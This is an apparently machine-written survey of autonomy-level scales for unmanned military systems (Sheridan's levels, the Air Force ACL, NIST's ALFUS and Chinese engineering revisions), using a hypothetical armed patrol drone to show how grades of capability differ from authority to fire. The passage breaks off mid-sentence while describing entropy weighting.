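# Autonomy levels for unmanned systems in Chinese military and industry writing

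## What an autonomy level measures, and the American scales Chinese authors began from

An autonomy level is a grade on a scale from remote control to full autonomy (全自主), given to aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and submarines with no crew aboard. Engineers and armed forces use these levels to write requirements for new unmanned systems, compare existing ones, or estimate how much work remains for the operator. Chinese university engineers, standards bodies, military theorists and academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have all published such scales. The engineering scales are based largely on American ones published between 1978 and 2008.

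Writers use "level" for at least three different quantities: capability, independence and engagement authority. Suppose an armed drone patrols a stretch of road at night, looking for a mobile air-defence launcher. Its capability is how hard a version of that task it can manage. A launcher on open gravel in clear weather is easier to find than one under netting between farm buildings while someone jams the satellite navigation. Its independence is how little it depends on people. An operator might steer it all night, or only launch it at dusk and collect it at dawn. Engagement authority is the right to decide that a particular vehicle on the road gets attacked, and it depends on orders, rules and law as well as on software.

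These quantities can change independently. A commander can drop the requirement that an officer approve every missile without changing what the drone can do. A landmine has almost no capability, yet once laid, it explodes without anyone's approval. So a high capability grade is not evidence that anyone has given the machine permission to fire, nor is a rule that a human must approve each shot evidence that the machine couldn't manage the attack alone.

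Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, argue that the US military itself still conflates these matters. They work with the Pentagon's National Defense University and want official definitions to specify who or what has the authority to decide, how far the machine interprets its surroundings, and how much human oversight it needs. They warn that a commander who believes a remotely controlled drone is "autonomous" will expect it to keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. Conversely, a commander who thinks of a drone as "remotely operated" when it can select targets will underestimate the chance that it attacks on its own.

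### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation (自动) means carrying out preset steps without an operator. Autonomy (自主) means sensing, deciding and acting on a task with limited or no human input, including in situations nobody scripted. The patrol drone is automatic when it holds its altitude and flies between programmed waypoints. It is autonomous, at least in this respect, if it meets an unexpected storm and works out a new route that still covers the road.

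Chinese engineers often put a third term, intelligence, between automation and autonomy. Li, Tang and colleagues do so in *Autonomy Evaluation Methods for the Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a 2015 conference review. In their account, an automatic system follows preset parameters and tolerates little error. An intelligent system works from information such as images, speech or sensor signals, using processing abilities its designers fixed in advance, and can absorb some error. An autonomous system can handle events its designers did not define beforehand, break a task into parts and recover from faults. The drone's camera software fits the middle category because it recognises launchers from a fixed library of shapes, which is more than following a timetable, but does not manage the mission.

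Calling a system automatic or autonomous doesn't establish who decides to attack. Annett and colleagues count some missile-defence interceptors as automatic systems, and describe defences that run the whole interception by preset steps once a person has authorised it. They also point out that one system can combine automatic functions, remote control and autonomous decisions. The patrol drone might fly to its area automatically, search it autonomously and fire only by remote command, so a single label for the whole aircraft would hide these differences.

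For the decision to attack, military writers usually speak of a loop, meaning the cycle from finding a target to firing on it:

- With a human in the loop (人在回路中), a person must approve each attack. The drone finds the launcher, sends the picture and waits.
- With a human on the loop (人在回路上), the drone proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop (人在回路外), no person has a part in the attack once someone has activated the drone.

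Whether a person is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on whether they can intervene. eVTOL News, a trade publication on electric aircraft, defines supervision as including the ability and willingness to step in, so a person who can only watch is an observer. By that test, an officer with a live video feed but no working abort command is out of the loop. An officer who starts the mission on the loop can also end up out of it if jamming cuts the link and the drone's instructions allow it to continue without one. If the drone is instead instructed to hold fire whenever the link fails, jamming may end the mission but does not remove the officer's veto.

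### Sheridan's levels of automation

The oldest of the scales came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles on the seabed, especially their manipulator arms and sensors, when a computer takes over part of the work. From that research came a ten-step scale of how a person and a computer can share a decision. Engineers call such scales levels of automation, or LOA. Applied to the armed drone at the moment when it finds a possible target, the steps look like this:

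| Step | What happens when a suspicious vehicle appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator studies the video, picks the target and fires, without help |
| 2 | The drone sets out all the possible targets and responses |
| 3 | The drone cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The drone recommends one |
| 5 | The drone carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | The drone gives the operator a limited time to veto, then attacks |
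| 7 | The drone attacks, then reports |
| 8 | The drone attacks and reports only if the operator asks |
| 9 | The drone attacks and reports only if its software rates the event worth reporting |
| 10 | The drone selects and attacks without reference to the operator |

This scale comes closer to measuring engagement authority than the two later American ones do. Steps 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, step 6 puts the human on the loop, and from step 7 upward the human is out of it, since a report after the explosion comes too late for anyone to object. The engineering difference between steps 5 and 6 is small, but if the operator stays silent, the system holds its attack at step 5 and carries it out at step 6. The scale does not measure task difficulty, so a crude drone that fires at every warm object on the road is at step 10.

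A single step also describes a single decision, but an attack involves several kinds of work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore gave each of four functions its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying out the action. They intended the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Under this model, the patrol drone might scan the road almost entirely by itself, label vehicles with a little human checking, leave the choice of target to an officer, and then guide the missile automatically. Averaging the four levels could produce a middle grade that hides the officer's control over the choice of target, which is the function that bears on engagement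 authority.

Such a scale also may not show how much control a person has. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, agree with the researcher Kaber that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match real life. Step 5 guarantees that the drone has an approval button and an officer whose job is to press it, but not that the officer looks carefully at the picture on the fortieth request of the night.

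### The Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels

The US Air Force Research Laboratory defined the second scale, the Autonomous Control Level, or ACL (自主控制等级), to grade unmanned aircraft. According to Li and colleagues, the Pentagon already used the scale in its roadmap for 2000 to 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that a team from the laboratory wrote in 2002 about how to measure autonomy.

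The structure of the ACL comes from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, conceived in the 1970s as a strategy for fighter pilots in air combat. For the patrol drone, observing means collecting images of the road. Orienting means working out that one shape is a launcher moving north that will reach a village in ten minutes. Deciding means choosing to attack, wait or call in another aircraft, and acting means flying the attack. The laboratory's table has a column for each of these four steps, and each row describes what an aircraft at that level can do at every step. An engineer assigns a level by finding the row that the aircraft satisfies. This is awkward when an aircraft's abilities are uneven. A drone with excellent sensors and no decision software, for example, belongs in a higher row for observing than for deciding.

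The scale became widely known in a shorter form, a chart of ten numbered levels in the US Department of Defense's *UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005), a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft systems. Level 1, the lowest, is "Remotely Guided". Level 2 is "Real Time Health/Diagnosis", meaning that the aircraft monitors its own condition. Level 3 is "Adapt to Failures & Flight Conditions", level 4 is "Onboard Route Replan" and level 5 is "Group Coordination". Levels 6 to 9 cover tactical replanning by a group, tactical goals for a group, distributed control and strategic goals for a group. Level 10 is "Fully Autonomous Swarms".

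Only the first four levels concern a single aircraft. From level 5 upward, the scale mostly measures teamwork, which is a form of capability. A lone drone that could find, select and attack launchers for weeks without human help would not qualify for level 5, and a group of unarmed survey drones that divided up a search area among themselves would outrank it.

The ten labels do not mention weapons, targets or permission. The Department of Defense discussed rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may fire) elsewhere in the same roadmap, under sensors. It wrote there that an aircraft delivering weapons must detect and identify a target well enough to satisfy those rules. The ACL would therefore give two identical drones the same grade even if only one needed an officer's approval for each missile. The department has since dealt with permission separately, including through a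 directive on autonomous weapons and a four-level model of human authority.

Chinese accounts commonly describe the ACL as running from 1, remote piloting, to 10, full autonomy. That starting point matches the 2005 chart, which has no level 0. The laboratory's own table, in the form that engineers usually reproduce, starts with level 0, "Remotely Piloted Vehicle", puts the execution of a preplanned mission at level 1, and ends with "Fully Autonomous" at level 10. The Chinese summary seems to combine the chart's starting point with the table's name for the top level. The mismatch matters most at the low end, where most aircraft of that period stood. A drone that an operator steers by radio is at level 1 on the chart but level 0 in the table, so a claim that an aircraft "reached level 1" is ambiguous unless the writer names the version.

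The 2005 roadmap already used "fully autonomous" inconsistently. It applied the phrase to the Condor, an experimental aircraft of the 1980s, because the Condor could fly from take-off to landing without human intervention. A few paragraphs later it used the same phrase for level 10, which described swarms that did not yet exist. The roadmap also treated autonomy as one of two basic ways to fly without a pilot aboard. Its example of autonomy was the Global Hawk, a reconnaissance aircraft that depends on its onboard computers. Its example of the other way, with a pilot in the loop, was the Predator, which depends on its data link. The Predator was the less autonomous of the two, although it was the one that carried missiles by then.

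### ALFUS and its three axes

The third scale, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), was meant to fix some of these problems and to cover every kind of unmanned system. It was developed by a working group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored and that held its first workshop in July 2003. The group drew its members from the armed services, other agencies and contractors. It worked at first for the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which then had the largest family of robots in the Department of Defense.

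*Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) set out an early version of the model, with separate tiers for a subsystem, a whole system and a system of systems, and levels inside each tier. Unlike the ACL, it puts a group of aircraft in a different tier from a single drone, so the group does not automatically get a higher level.

The vocabulary volume, NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act in order to achieve goals that its human operators or another system have assigned. The working group then described this ability along three axes:

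- Mission complexity covers matters such as time limits, precision, cooperation with other units, the presence of an adversary and the amount of knowledge the task requires.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, light, buildings, moving objects and electronic interference.
- Human independence covers how much of the sensing, planning and deciding the machine does for itself.

NIST used a washing machine to explain why all three are needed. It runs a wash cycle without human help, but its level of autonomy is low because the job is simple and the inside of the drum is largely predictable. The same is true of the patrol drone if it flies to fixed coordinates in an empty desert and releases a missile without help.

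To assign a grade, evaluators first score individual metrics, such as the percentage of the mission that the onboard computers plan and execute or the time that people spend interacting with the system. Each axis score is the weighted average of its metric scores, (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), where m₁, m₂ and so on are the metric scores and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights. Evaluators can then average the three axis scores into one index, although NIST warned that such an index is probably an over-simplification.

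Some invented scores out of ten show why. If the desert drone scores 9 for human independence, 2 for mission complexity and 1 for environmental complexity, its index with equal weights is 4. A drone that follows launchers through a crowded city and asks an officer before every shot might score 4, 8 and 9, which gives an index of 7. The drone that needs permission scores higher than the one that fires alone because the index also counts the complexity of the mission and the environment. In strict ALFUS usage, "autonomy level" covers only the human-independence axis, with the other two as context, so the city drone has an autonomy level of 4 and an overall capability of 7. A reader who meets "level 7" in a paper that cites ALFUS has to find out which of these the writer calculated. The abbreviation LOA is also ambiguous, because NIST uses it for "level of autonomy" and Sheridan's successors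 use it for "levels of automation".

NIST described three reference points along the range. At the lowest, an operator remotely controls simple tasks in a simple environment. In the middle, a system plans and executes tasks for a mission that an operator specifies, and it relies on the operator for about half of the input. At the highest, a system completes all its missions, including the most complex, adapts to the broadest changes in its surroundings, and can operate without operator intervention. NIST also used "fully autonomous" for a mode of operation in which a system accomplishes its assigned mission without human intervention "within a defined scope". The desert drone could operate in that mode while its overall capability stayed near the bottom of the range.

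Li and colleagues objected that the three axes are not always independent of one another in practice, so an evaluator needs a complicated model to bring them to a common standard. NIST's own list of what makes a mission complex supports this objection. It includes the requirements for human independence, so the same feature of a drone can raise two scores at once. The NIST working group also left open how to measure the abilities that make a machine independent of people.

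ALFUS covers engagement authority only indirectly. NIST listed rules of engagement and the "authority hierarchy" for carrying out plans as factors in mission complexity, along with ammunition management and the presence of adversaries. Strict rules about firing therefore make a drone's mission more complex, and a drone that can follow them is rated more capable. This is reasonable for engineers building software that must follow such rules, but it does not identify who gives permission to fire. The human-independence axis is closer to that question, and NIST's vocabulary includes four kinds of human involvement: "human-operated", "human-assisted", "human-delegated" and "human-supervised". But a supervisor in this sense monitors the system and intervenes mainly at the level of the mission. An officer who sends the drone to the road and follows its progress through the night therefore counts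 as a supervisor, even if the officer could not stop a particular missile.

### The route to Chinese authors

The Pentagon's planning documents made the ACL known abroad. Li and colleagues, whose first author worked at the PLA University of Science and Technology in Nanjing, credit three roadmaps for unmanned aircraft, covering periods that began in 2000, 2002 and 2005, with making it a widely recognised standard. Their review is about ground vehicles, but its history begins with this scale for aircraft. The Department of Defense merged its plans for aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels in 2007, and ALFUS then provided one vocabulary for all of them.

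Li and colleagues report that researchers generally adopt the ALFUS definition of autonomy, but they restate it as the level of performance a system achieves when executing a task in a dynamic and unstructured environment. They keep human independence as one of the three factors but leave out the operators who assign the goals, whom NIST had included in its definition. By 2015 Chinese researchers had published their own work on autonomous control levels and on how to evaluate autonomy, and engineers at Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, had reworked the ACL.

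## Chinese revisions of the American scales in engineering papers

Chinese engineers described the American scales for several years before they changed them. Specialists presented work on control levels for unmanned aircraft at a Chinese–Russian seminar in Beijing in April 2005, and a 2007 conference paper analysed how foreign laboratories measured autonomy. Wang and Liu (2012), of the Shenyang Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recount this history in *Evaluation methods for the autonomy of unmanned systems*. They judged that Chinese research was still in its infancy and mostly introduced, analysed and tracked foreign work.

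According to the comparison in *A Review of Swarm Robotic Systems Property Evaluation Research* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed a seven-level scale in 2010, and a Beihang group proposed a nine-level scale in 2011. Both scales range from the autonomy of a single aircraft to that of a group.

### Levels as pilot behaviour

In *UAV Autonomous Control Levels and System Structure*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2011) wanted a scale that would show how far Chinese drones had come and which technology to develop next. The four were from Beihang and AVIC, the state aircraft maker. Their premise is that a drone's level should match the level of intelligent behaviour it can carry out in place of a pilot. They therefore first ranked the kinds of intelligent control that people exercise, then turned to the American levels.

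Their bibliography includes a 1993 paper by Stengel on intelligent flight control and a 1987 article by Kihlstrom on the "cognitive unconscious", the mental work that people do without being aware of it. These citations suggest, but don't prove, that the ranking separates what a pilot does by reflex from what a pilot thinks through. On such a ranking, the patrol drone would get little credit for holding its altitude in gusty wind and more for noticing that a launcher is heading towards a village and planning an approach from the other side.

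Chen and colleagues then made two changes to the American scale. They deleted "distributed control", the eighth level on the Pentagon's chart, because they did not consider it an intelligent activity. In distributed control, each aircraft in a group works out its own part of the plan without a leader. There is a good case for the deletion, since the term describes where the computing happens. If four drones divide a road among themselves, one may be planning for the group or all four may be negotiating, and an observer might see no difference.

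But the same test would also remove levels that the authors apparently kept. No single pilot sets the strategic goals of a group, and a fully autonomous swarm has no counterpart in one cockpit. Distributed control also matters in combat, whether or not it reflects intelligence. A group without a leader keeps working after the enemy shoots down any one of its members. An officer who wants to stop it may have to reach every aircraft, because there is no lead aircraft to pass on the order.

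The deletion leaves nine levels. If Chen and colleagues number them from 1 to 9, "strategic goals for a group" moves from ninth place to eighth, and "level 8" has different meanings on the Pentagon's chart and the Beihang scale. This would add to the confusion over whether remote piloting is level 0 or level 1.

The second change was to rename the levels after their military uses. The abstract mentions the new names but doesn't list them. In later Chinese reviews, Wang and Liu write that the scale covers autonomy functions, types of autonomy, attributes of intelligence and the ability to share information, and Wu and colleagues record nine levels on four dimensions. None of these descriptions shows which levels involve attack.

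Wang and Liu read the American scale in military terms. In their account, aircraft below level 3 work by remote control, and those above it begin to fight, for example by firing weapons. A single aircraft's control of its fire peaks at level 4, and level 10 is war between groups of drones. They complain that "cooperation" has no fixed meaning from level 5 upward, because it can mean a ground attack or reconnaissance.

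None of the Pentagon's labels mentions weapons, so they do not support much of Wang and Liu's reading. The Predator was flown remotely, which puts it near the bottom of the scale, yet it carried missiles. Their reading does show how easily an engineer can take a grade for flying as one for combat.

Wu and colleagues, at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, credit the Beihang scale with adding measures of intelligence and communication, but object that it lacks a model of how a system produces autonomous behaviour. This is a little surprising, because Chen and colleagues say they provide a system structure and a set of function modules to support every level. The two positions are compatible if Wu and colleagues want a sequence of steps, like the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), rather than a list of modules. They praise the US Air Force Research Laboratory's table and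 the defence university's seven levels because both are based on that loop. They also fault the seven levels for defining task ability too simply, and ALFUS for leaving out a system's internal abilities.

### Skill and permission

Even if the pilot comparison works perfectly, a drone's grade doesn't settle whether it may fire. A drone could earn the top grade because it can do everything a good pilot can, including finding a launcher under netting, telling it apart from a farm lorry, weighing the danger to the village and hitting the launcher. A human pilot's skills don't settle the question either. A pilot might have orders to fire only in self-defence one night and to attack any launcher in a given area the next. The pilot's skills are the same on both nights, so a scale built from those skills would give both nights the same grade.

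Even if a scale graded judgement about permission, it would be measuring an ability, and a drone's grade wouldn't record whether anyone had given it authority. A defender of the comparison could argue that a scale that took pilot equivalence seriously would have to grade this judgement, because it is part of a pilot's skill. Good pilots know the rules of engagement, notice when a target falls outside them, and call back for clearance when unsure. A high grade would then help a commander decide how much to delegate, since a drone that follows rules well is a better candidate for authority.

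The phrase "in place of the pilot" makes it easy to miss the difference between skill and authority. A pilot has skill and the authority, delegated by superiors within limits, to use it, while a machine that can do what the pilot does has only the skill. Chen and colleagues do not deal with who approves an attack, either in the premise they state or in the changes they announce.

### The cobweb model

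Wang and Liu started from technology instead of pilots. In their view, a system's key technologies determine how autonomous it is. Their definition of autonomy is close to the one that Li and colleagues later used, with the addition that the system should keep human involvement to a minimum. Before proposing a method of their own, they sorted the existing ones into five families:

- single ladders, such as Sheridan's levels of automation
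- charts that plot a level against the year in which it should arrive, as the Pentagon's roadmaps do
- three-axis methods, such as ALFUS
- lookup tables, such as one from Draper Laboratory, a US research organisation, which grades mobility, task planning and awareness of the situation on four levels each
- formulas

Besides Sheridan's ladder, Wang and Liu give the example of one from NASA, which found the Air Force scale too long and too specific for high-altitude scientific flights. NASA's ladder has six levels. The first five are defined by the share of human involvement, which is 100 per cent at level 0, then 80, 50, 20 and less than 5 per cent. Level 5 is cooperation between aircraft. Wang and Liu describe an aircraft at level 4, "complete autonomy", as having "the ability and authority to make a comprehensive decision". Engineering scales rarely mention authority, and NASA wrote this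 one for aircraft that carry instruments.

The formulas reward a closer look, because they make it plain what counting human involvement leaves out. Curtin and colleagues wrote one for underwater robots, and Wang and Liu and Li and colleagues both reproduce it. In the second version it reads:

A = Cₙ × (S_C / E)⁻ⁱ × (S_T / T)⁻ʲ

Here A is autonomy and Cₙ is an index that depends on the task. S_C / E is the share of transmitted information that consists of control commands, and S_T / T is the share of the mission during which someone is controlling the vehicle. The evaluator chooses the exponents i and j. Autonomy rises as either share falls.

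Suppose the patrol drone flies for ten hours, an operator steers it for one, and steering commands make up a fifth of the data traffic. With Cₙ, i and j all equal to 1, its autonomy is 5 × 10 = 50. If an officer must also approve the night's only missile, which takes ten seconds, control time rises from 3,600 to 3,610 seconds and the score falls to about 49.9. The data ratio hardly changes because the approval is only a few bits. The formula therefore gives almost the same grade to a drone that needs permission to kill and one that doesn't, because it counts how much people intervene and gives no extra weight to the decision that matters most.

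The cobweb model is Wang and Liu's own proposal. Evaluators draw several axes from a centre point, one for each technology they consider important, and mark a level from 1 to 9 on each. Joining the marks produces a figure like a spider's web. In Wang and Liu's worked example, a drone scores 3 for navigation, 2 for reconnaissance, 2 for attack, 3 for collaboration and 1 for interaction.

They leave the five scores separate, which avoids the problem with averages in ALFUS. An average of 2.2 would hide that interaction is the drone's weakest point. They also say that a system's level is relative to its task, so the same drone can have one web for mapping a coastline and another for the road patrol.

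The nine levels raise a harder problem because Wang and Liu take them from the Technology Readiness Levels, a scale that NASA introduced to manage space projects. That scale grades how mature a technology is, from a basic principle to a system proven in operation, and a mature technology need not be autonomous. A missile that a person on the ground aims and fires can be as mature as any weapon in service, so on a strict reading it would earn a 9 on the attack axis even though a human made every decision.

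Interaction is ambiguous in a similar way. In ALFUS, a high score for human independence means that people do little. In the cobweb, a high score for interaction should mean that the technology connecting people and machines works well, which could make human control tighter. A drone that sends its officer a clear picture and immediately obeys a veto should score high on this axis, but an evaluator trained on ALFUS might score it low. It is unclear from Wang and Liu's short example which meaning they intend.

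Wu and colleagues like the model's generality and the freedom to add axes, but point out that its results depend on how evaluators choose the axes and define the levels. As guidance, Wang and Liu suggest comparing systems that share a mission or a type of platform, and taking the scores from experience or experiments. They do not say how to handle axes that affect each other, a problem Li and colleagues also objected to in ALFUS.

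The drone in the example has an attack axis and an interaction axis, but Wang and Liu do not discuss who approves an attack. Their closest remark is that evaluating underwater robots also matters for determining legal responsibility, a point they do not develop.

### Ground vehicles, and what counts as intelligent

Li and colleagues distinguish between automation, intelligence and autonomy in a way that conflicts with the Beihang premise. Chen and colleagues treat a higher control level as a higher level of human intelligence, but Li and colleagues make intelligence the middle grade. In their scheme, autonomy builds on intelligence and draws on knowledge, such as the results of planning a route or dividing up a task.

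Under Li and colleagues' definitions, a weapon can kill without human approval and still not count as autonomous. A patrol drone that fires at every shape matching its library of launchers, with no person involved in the attack, would be at most intelligent, because it only applies a recognition ability that its designers built in. It would be autonomous if it worked out that a vanished launcher had probably driven into an orchard and changed its search accordingly.

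A low percentage of human involvement can be misleading. In 1995 Navlab 5, a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, crossed North America and drove itself for 2,797 of the 2,840 miles. The human share was below 2 per cent, but people still worked the brake and the throttle, so the figure mainly describes the steering. Readers of such a percentage need to know which functions the evaluators counted.

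The 2007 Urban Challenge, a race run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was a better test. Vehicles drove 96 kilometres through mock city streets, where they had to obey traffic signals, merge with other cars and avoid accidents. The organisers judged them on completion time, penalties, safety and choice of route. Evaluators can therefore measure obedience to rules, at least when the rules are as definite as traffic law. A similar test could grade the pilot-like skill of staying within rules of engagement, although "do not fire if civilians are too close" is much harder to score than stopping at a red light. Li and colleagues don't draw this connection. They also don't discuss who approves an attack, although several of them worked at PLA institutions.

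They conclude that developing a universal evaluation method is an important challenge, and attribute the difficulty to technological gaps, cultural differences and secrecy. Wang and Liu had given almost the same reasons three years earlier.

### Grading the swarm

The Xi'an group later published a scale that addresses its criticism of the Beihang scale. In *Evaluation models and methods for intelligence of unmanned swarm systems*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) grade a swarm at each step of a collective OODA loop. They call the result a level of intelligence and illustrate it with a swarm that searches for objects.

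| Level | Name | What the swarm can do in a search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team coordination (团队协调) | Find stationary objects in simple, known surroundings, along a fixed path |
| 2 | Behaviour planning (行为规划) | Find moving objects and plan its own search path |
| 3 | Task reconfiguration (任务重构) | Switch sensors and search modes, and replan its path in complex, known surroundings |
| 4 | Cooperative game-playing (合作博弈) | Sense threats, tell friend from foe, make small tactical plans and complete tactical goals by itself |
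| 5 | Collaborative cognition (协同认知) | Work in unknown, complex surroundings, choose its own targets and make small strategic plans |
| 6 | Group reason (群体理智) | Do all this and pursue long-term strategic goals |

Every level of this scale describes a group, so operating as a group does not raise a system's level as it does on the Air Force scale. The levels differ in how much the swarm understands and how far ahead it plans.

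For an attack, the step from level 4 to level 5 would matter most. A level 4 swarm can tell an enemy vehicle from a friendly one, and a level 5 swarm chooses which objects to pursue. "Target" in this example means something to look for, and nothing in the table involves firing, but the software that picks what to search for could also pick what to hit. The table has no column for the human, so a swarm could be rated level 5 whether or not it submits each choice to an officer.

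At the sixth and highest level of the general version of the scale, the swarm forms strategic intent with full autonomy, so it could set its own goals. This departs from NIST's definition of autonomy, in which people or another system assign the goals. It is hard to imagine a commander wanting a swarm to set its own goals unprompted, but the scale has no entry for authority, so it can't be used to record that a commander has withheld permission.

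Shen and colleagues also break each ability down into measurable parameters. The parameters for decisions are processor and data-bus frequency, communication range and transmission rate, and the accuracy and speed of the swarm's planning. They describe how well the swarm can decide, but not whether it needs approval.

### Phases of combat and the people who fight

Engineers have also questioned whether an aircraft should have one fixed level. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, at Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute, built a model in which a combat drone's control level changes as the fight proceeds (*Management of UCAV's autonomous control level based on process*, 2012). The patrol drone, for instance, might fly to the road at a high level and drop to a lower one when it finds a launcher, so that an officer takes part in the attack.

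A level that changes during the mission is more like a permission than a grade for the airframe, because someone or something has to set it. If the officer sets it, the officer keeps control over how much the drone may do, but if software sets it, the drone can raise its own level during a fight. The abstract describes a mathematical model for managing the level dynamically but does not specify who has final authority.

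Liu, Dou and Wang of the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designs fighters, also take up the idea of grading by phase in *Overview of Development of Autonomous Evaluation Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024). After reviewing foreign methods, they recommend that China build its own framework, suited to its plans for autonomous air combat. They say it should cover every phase of combat and include the views of both "engineers" and "combatants".

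That pairing has an American precedent. Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022), in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, a report from the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, proposed a framework for autonomy in unmanned aircraft. In a magazine article with the same title, Deptula, Penny and Olsen (2022) compared how fighters and engineers think about autonomous drones and derived five levels from the comparison. They hoped the US Air Force would adopt the levels so the two groups could work together. Taiwan's defence ministry published a Chinese translation that August. Liu, Dou and Wang were writing about foreign frameworks and may have taken the pairing from there, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish it.

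Bringing in combatants could change what a scale measures. An engineer who builds the patrol drone needs to know whether it can recognise a launcher in rain. The officer responsible for it also needs to know when it will ask for approval and what it will do if nobody answers. A scale designed around the officer's needs would have to cover authority. But the recommendation could equally lead to a scale that describes combat skills in pilots' language and has the same gap as the pilot comparison. Liu, Dou and Wang's summary of their proposal does not mention approval.

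Other recent reviews treat autonomy as a matter of military performance. In *Review of UAV Autonomous Grade Evaluation*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), also from Northwestern Polytechnical University, observe that human involvement in the military is declining. They treat this as a new difficulty in evaluating the combat effectiveness of drones, and they set out to analyse the problems of choosing indicators and methods. Their abstract does not discuss who should hold the authority that people give up. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), who reviewed tests of unmanned swarms, likewise complain of unclear indicators, vague standards and backward methods.

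Some of the newest work moves away from level scales. Zou, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Systems Based on Task Models*, propose measuring autonomy through models of particular tasks, with quantitative metrics for different scenarios. This takes up Wang and Liu's point that a level is relative to the task. For the patrol drone, it would replace "level 6" with a set of results for patrolling a given type of road in given weather. Such results are more informative but harder to compare across aircraft that do different jobs.

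Engineers working on air combat often classify by technique, although the pressure to remove people from decisions is strongest there because events move so fast. *A review of autonomous maneuver decision methods for unmanned combat aerial vehicle* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024, in a 2025 journal issue) covers mathematical solutions, data-driven methods and optimisation algorithms, and compares several of them in simulated fights. "Decision" here means the choice of the next manoeuvre, which a drone could make many times in a dogfight and still have to wait for a person before it fires.

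## Studies that calculate a level for a given aircraft or vessel

The scales described so far set out what a system at each level can do, but most aircraft partly fit several levels, so an evaluator still has to decide which one to assign. Yan and Liu (2023), of the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, a PLA institution, turned this decision into a calculation in *Combination weighting based cloud model evaluation of autonomous capability of ground-attack UAV*. They graded three unnamed ground-attack drones and published most of their numbers, so a reader can redo much of the work by hand.

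### A scale built around the mission

Yan and Liu argue that LOA, the ACL and ALFUS follow the development of technology and pay too little attention to whether a drone can do its task. A commander who knows that an aircraft is at ACL level 4 still doesn't know how hard a mission to give it. They also find the levels coarse, with too little detail about the separate abilities each one requires. The first criticism applies more to the ACL than to ALFUS, which has an axis for mission complexity.

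Their own scale has five levels, each covering a band of scores out of 100.

| Level | Score | Mission | Planning and decisions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | One aircraft, simple planned task | Carries out a preprogrammed plan | Attacks ground targets alone |
| II | 25–50 | One aircraft, complex planned task | Adapts its plan to its flight condition | Attacks alone and assesses the damage |
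| III | 50–75 | One aircraft, task planned in real time | Replans its route | Avoids some threats in time |
| IV | 75–90 | Several aircraft cooperating | Lead aircraft assigns tactical decisions | Aircraft support each other's attacks |
| V | 90–100 | Fully autonomous swarm | Swarm makes strategic decisions, without needing a single leader | Swarm attacks together |

The full version also describes perception, safety management and learning at each level. Yan and Liu say levels I to III describe existing single aircraft, citing the 2011 scale by Chen and colleagues, and regard levels IV and V as reasonable conjectures about groups. The scale includes attack from level I, so the patrol drone could fire missiles even at that level.

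### The 19 indicators

To get from an aircraft to a score, Yan and Liu modelled the drone on human cognition. A person perceives, plans, acts, looks after their own safety without thinking about it, and learns. They gave the drone five matching groups of abilities and split these into 19 indicators:

- Perception and detection: awareness of the situation, perception of the surroundings, target detection, and fusion of information.
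- Planning and decision-making: mission planning, understanding of instructions, tactical decisions, and adaptation to the environment.
- Combat execution: flight, penetration of defences, ground attack, communication links, and survivability.
- Safety management: monitoring the aircraft's health, and resisting jamming and deception.
- Learning and evolution: human–machine fusion, training, memory of past behaviour, and networking with other aircraft.

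They then give each indicator a value for each of the three aircraft, using four kinds of source. Formulas turn basic parameters, such as payload, ceiling, engine power and number of missiles, into values for target detection, information fusion, penetration, ground attack, communication links and survivability. Methods from earlier publications supply the values for situation awareness, mission planning and tactical decisions. Experts rate six indicators on a scale from 1 to 9, including all four in the learning group. A laboratory flight simulator supplies the values for the remaining four, which are flight, understanding of instructions, health management and resistance to jamming.

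One of the simulator's outputs is the volume of command data transmitted, which seems to be an input to the indicator for understanding instructions. Yan and Liu treat a higher value as better for all 19 indicators. In Curtin's formula for underwater robots, described above, more command traffic means the vehicle is less autonomous.

### Two sets of weights

Nineteen numbers need weights before anyone can add them up, and Yan and Liu calculate two sets.

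The first set comes from experts in unmanned combat, who compare the indicators in pairs. These comparisons often conflict. Suppose an expert rates target detection three times as important as flight, flight twice as important as memory, and target detection four times as important as memory. The first two ratings imply that target detection is six times as important as memory, not four. In the traditional method (the analytic hierarchy process), the expert has to revise the ratings. Yan and Liu instead calculate the consistent set of ratios closest to them. In this example, they would multiply each indicator's three ratings, including a 1 for comparison with itself, and take the cube root, which gives 2.29 for target detection, 0.87 for flight and 0.50 for memory. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 62, 24 and 14 per cent. This saves time but hides a contradiction that might have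 shown that the expert was unsure.

The second set comes from the data. For each indicator, Yan and Liu look at how unevenly the three aircraft share the total, which they measure by entropy:

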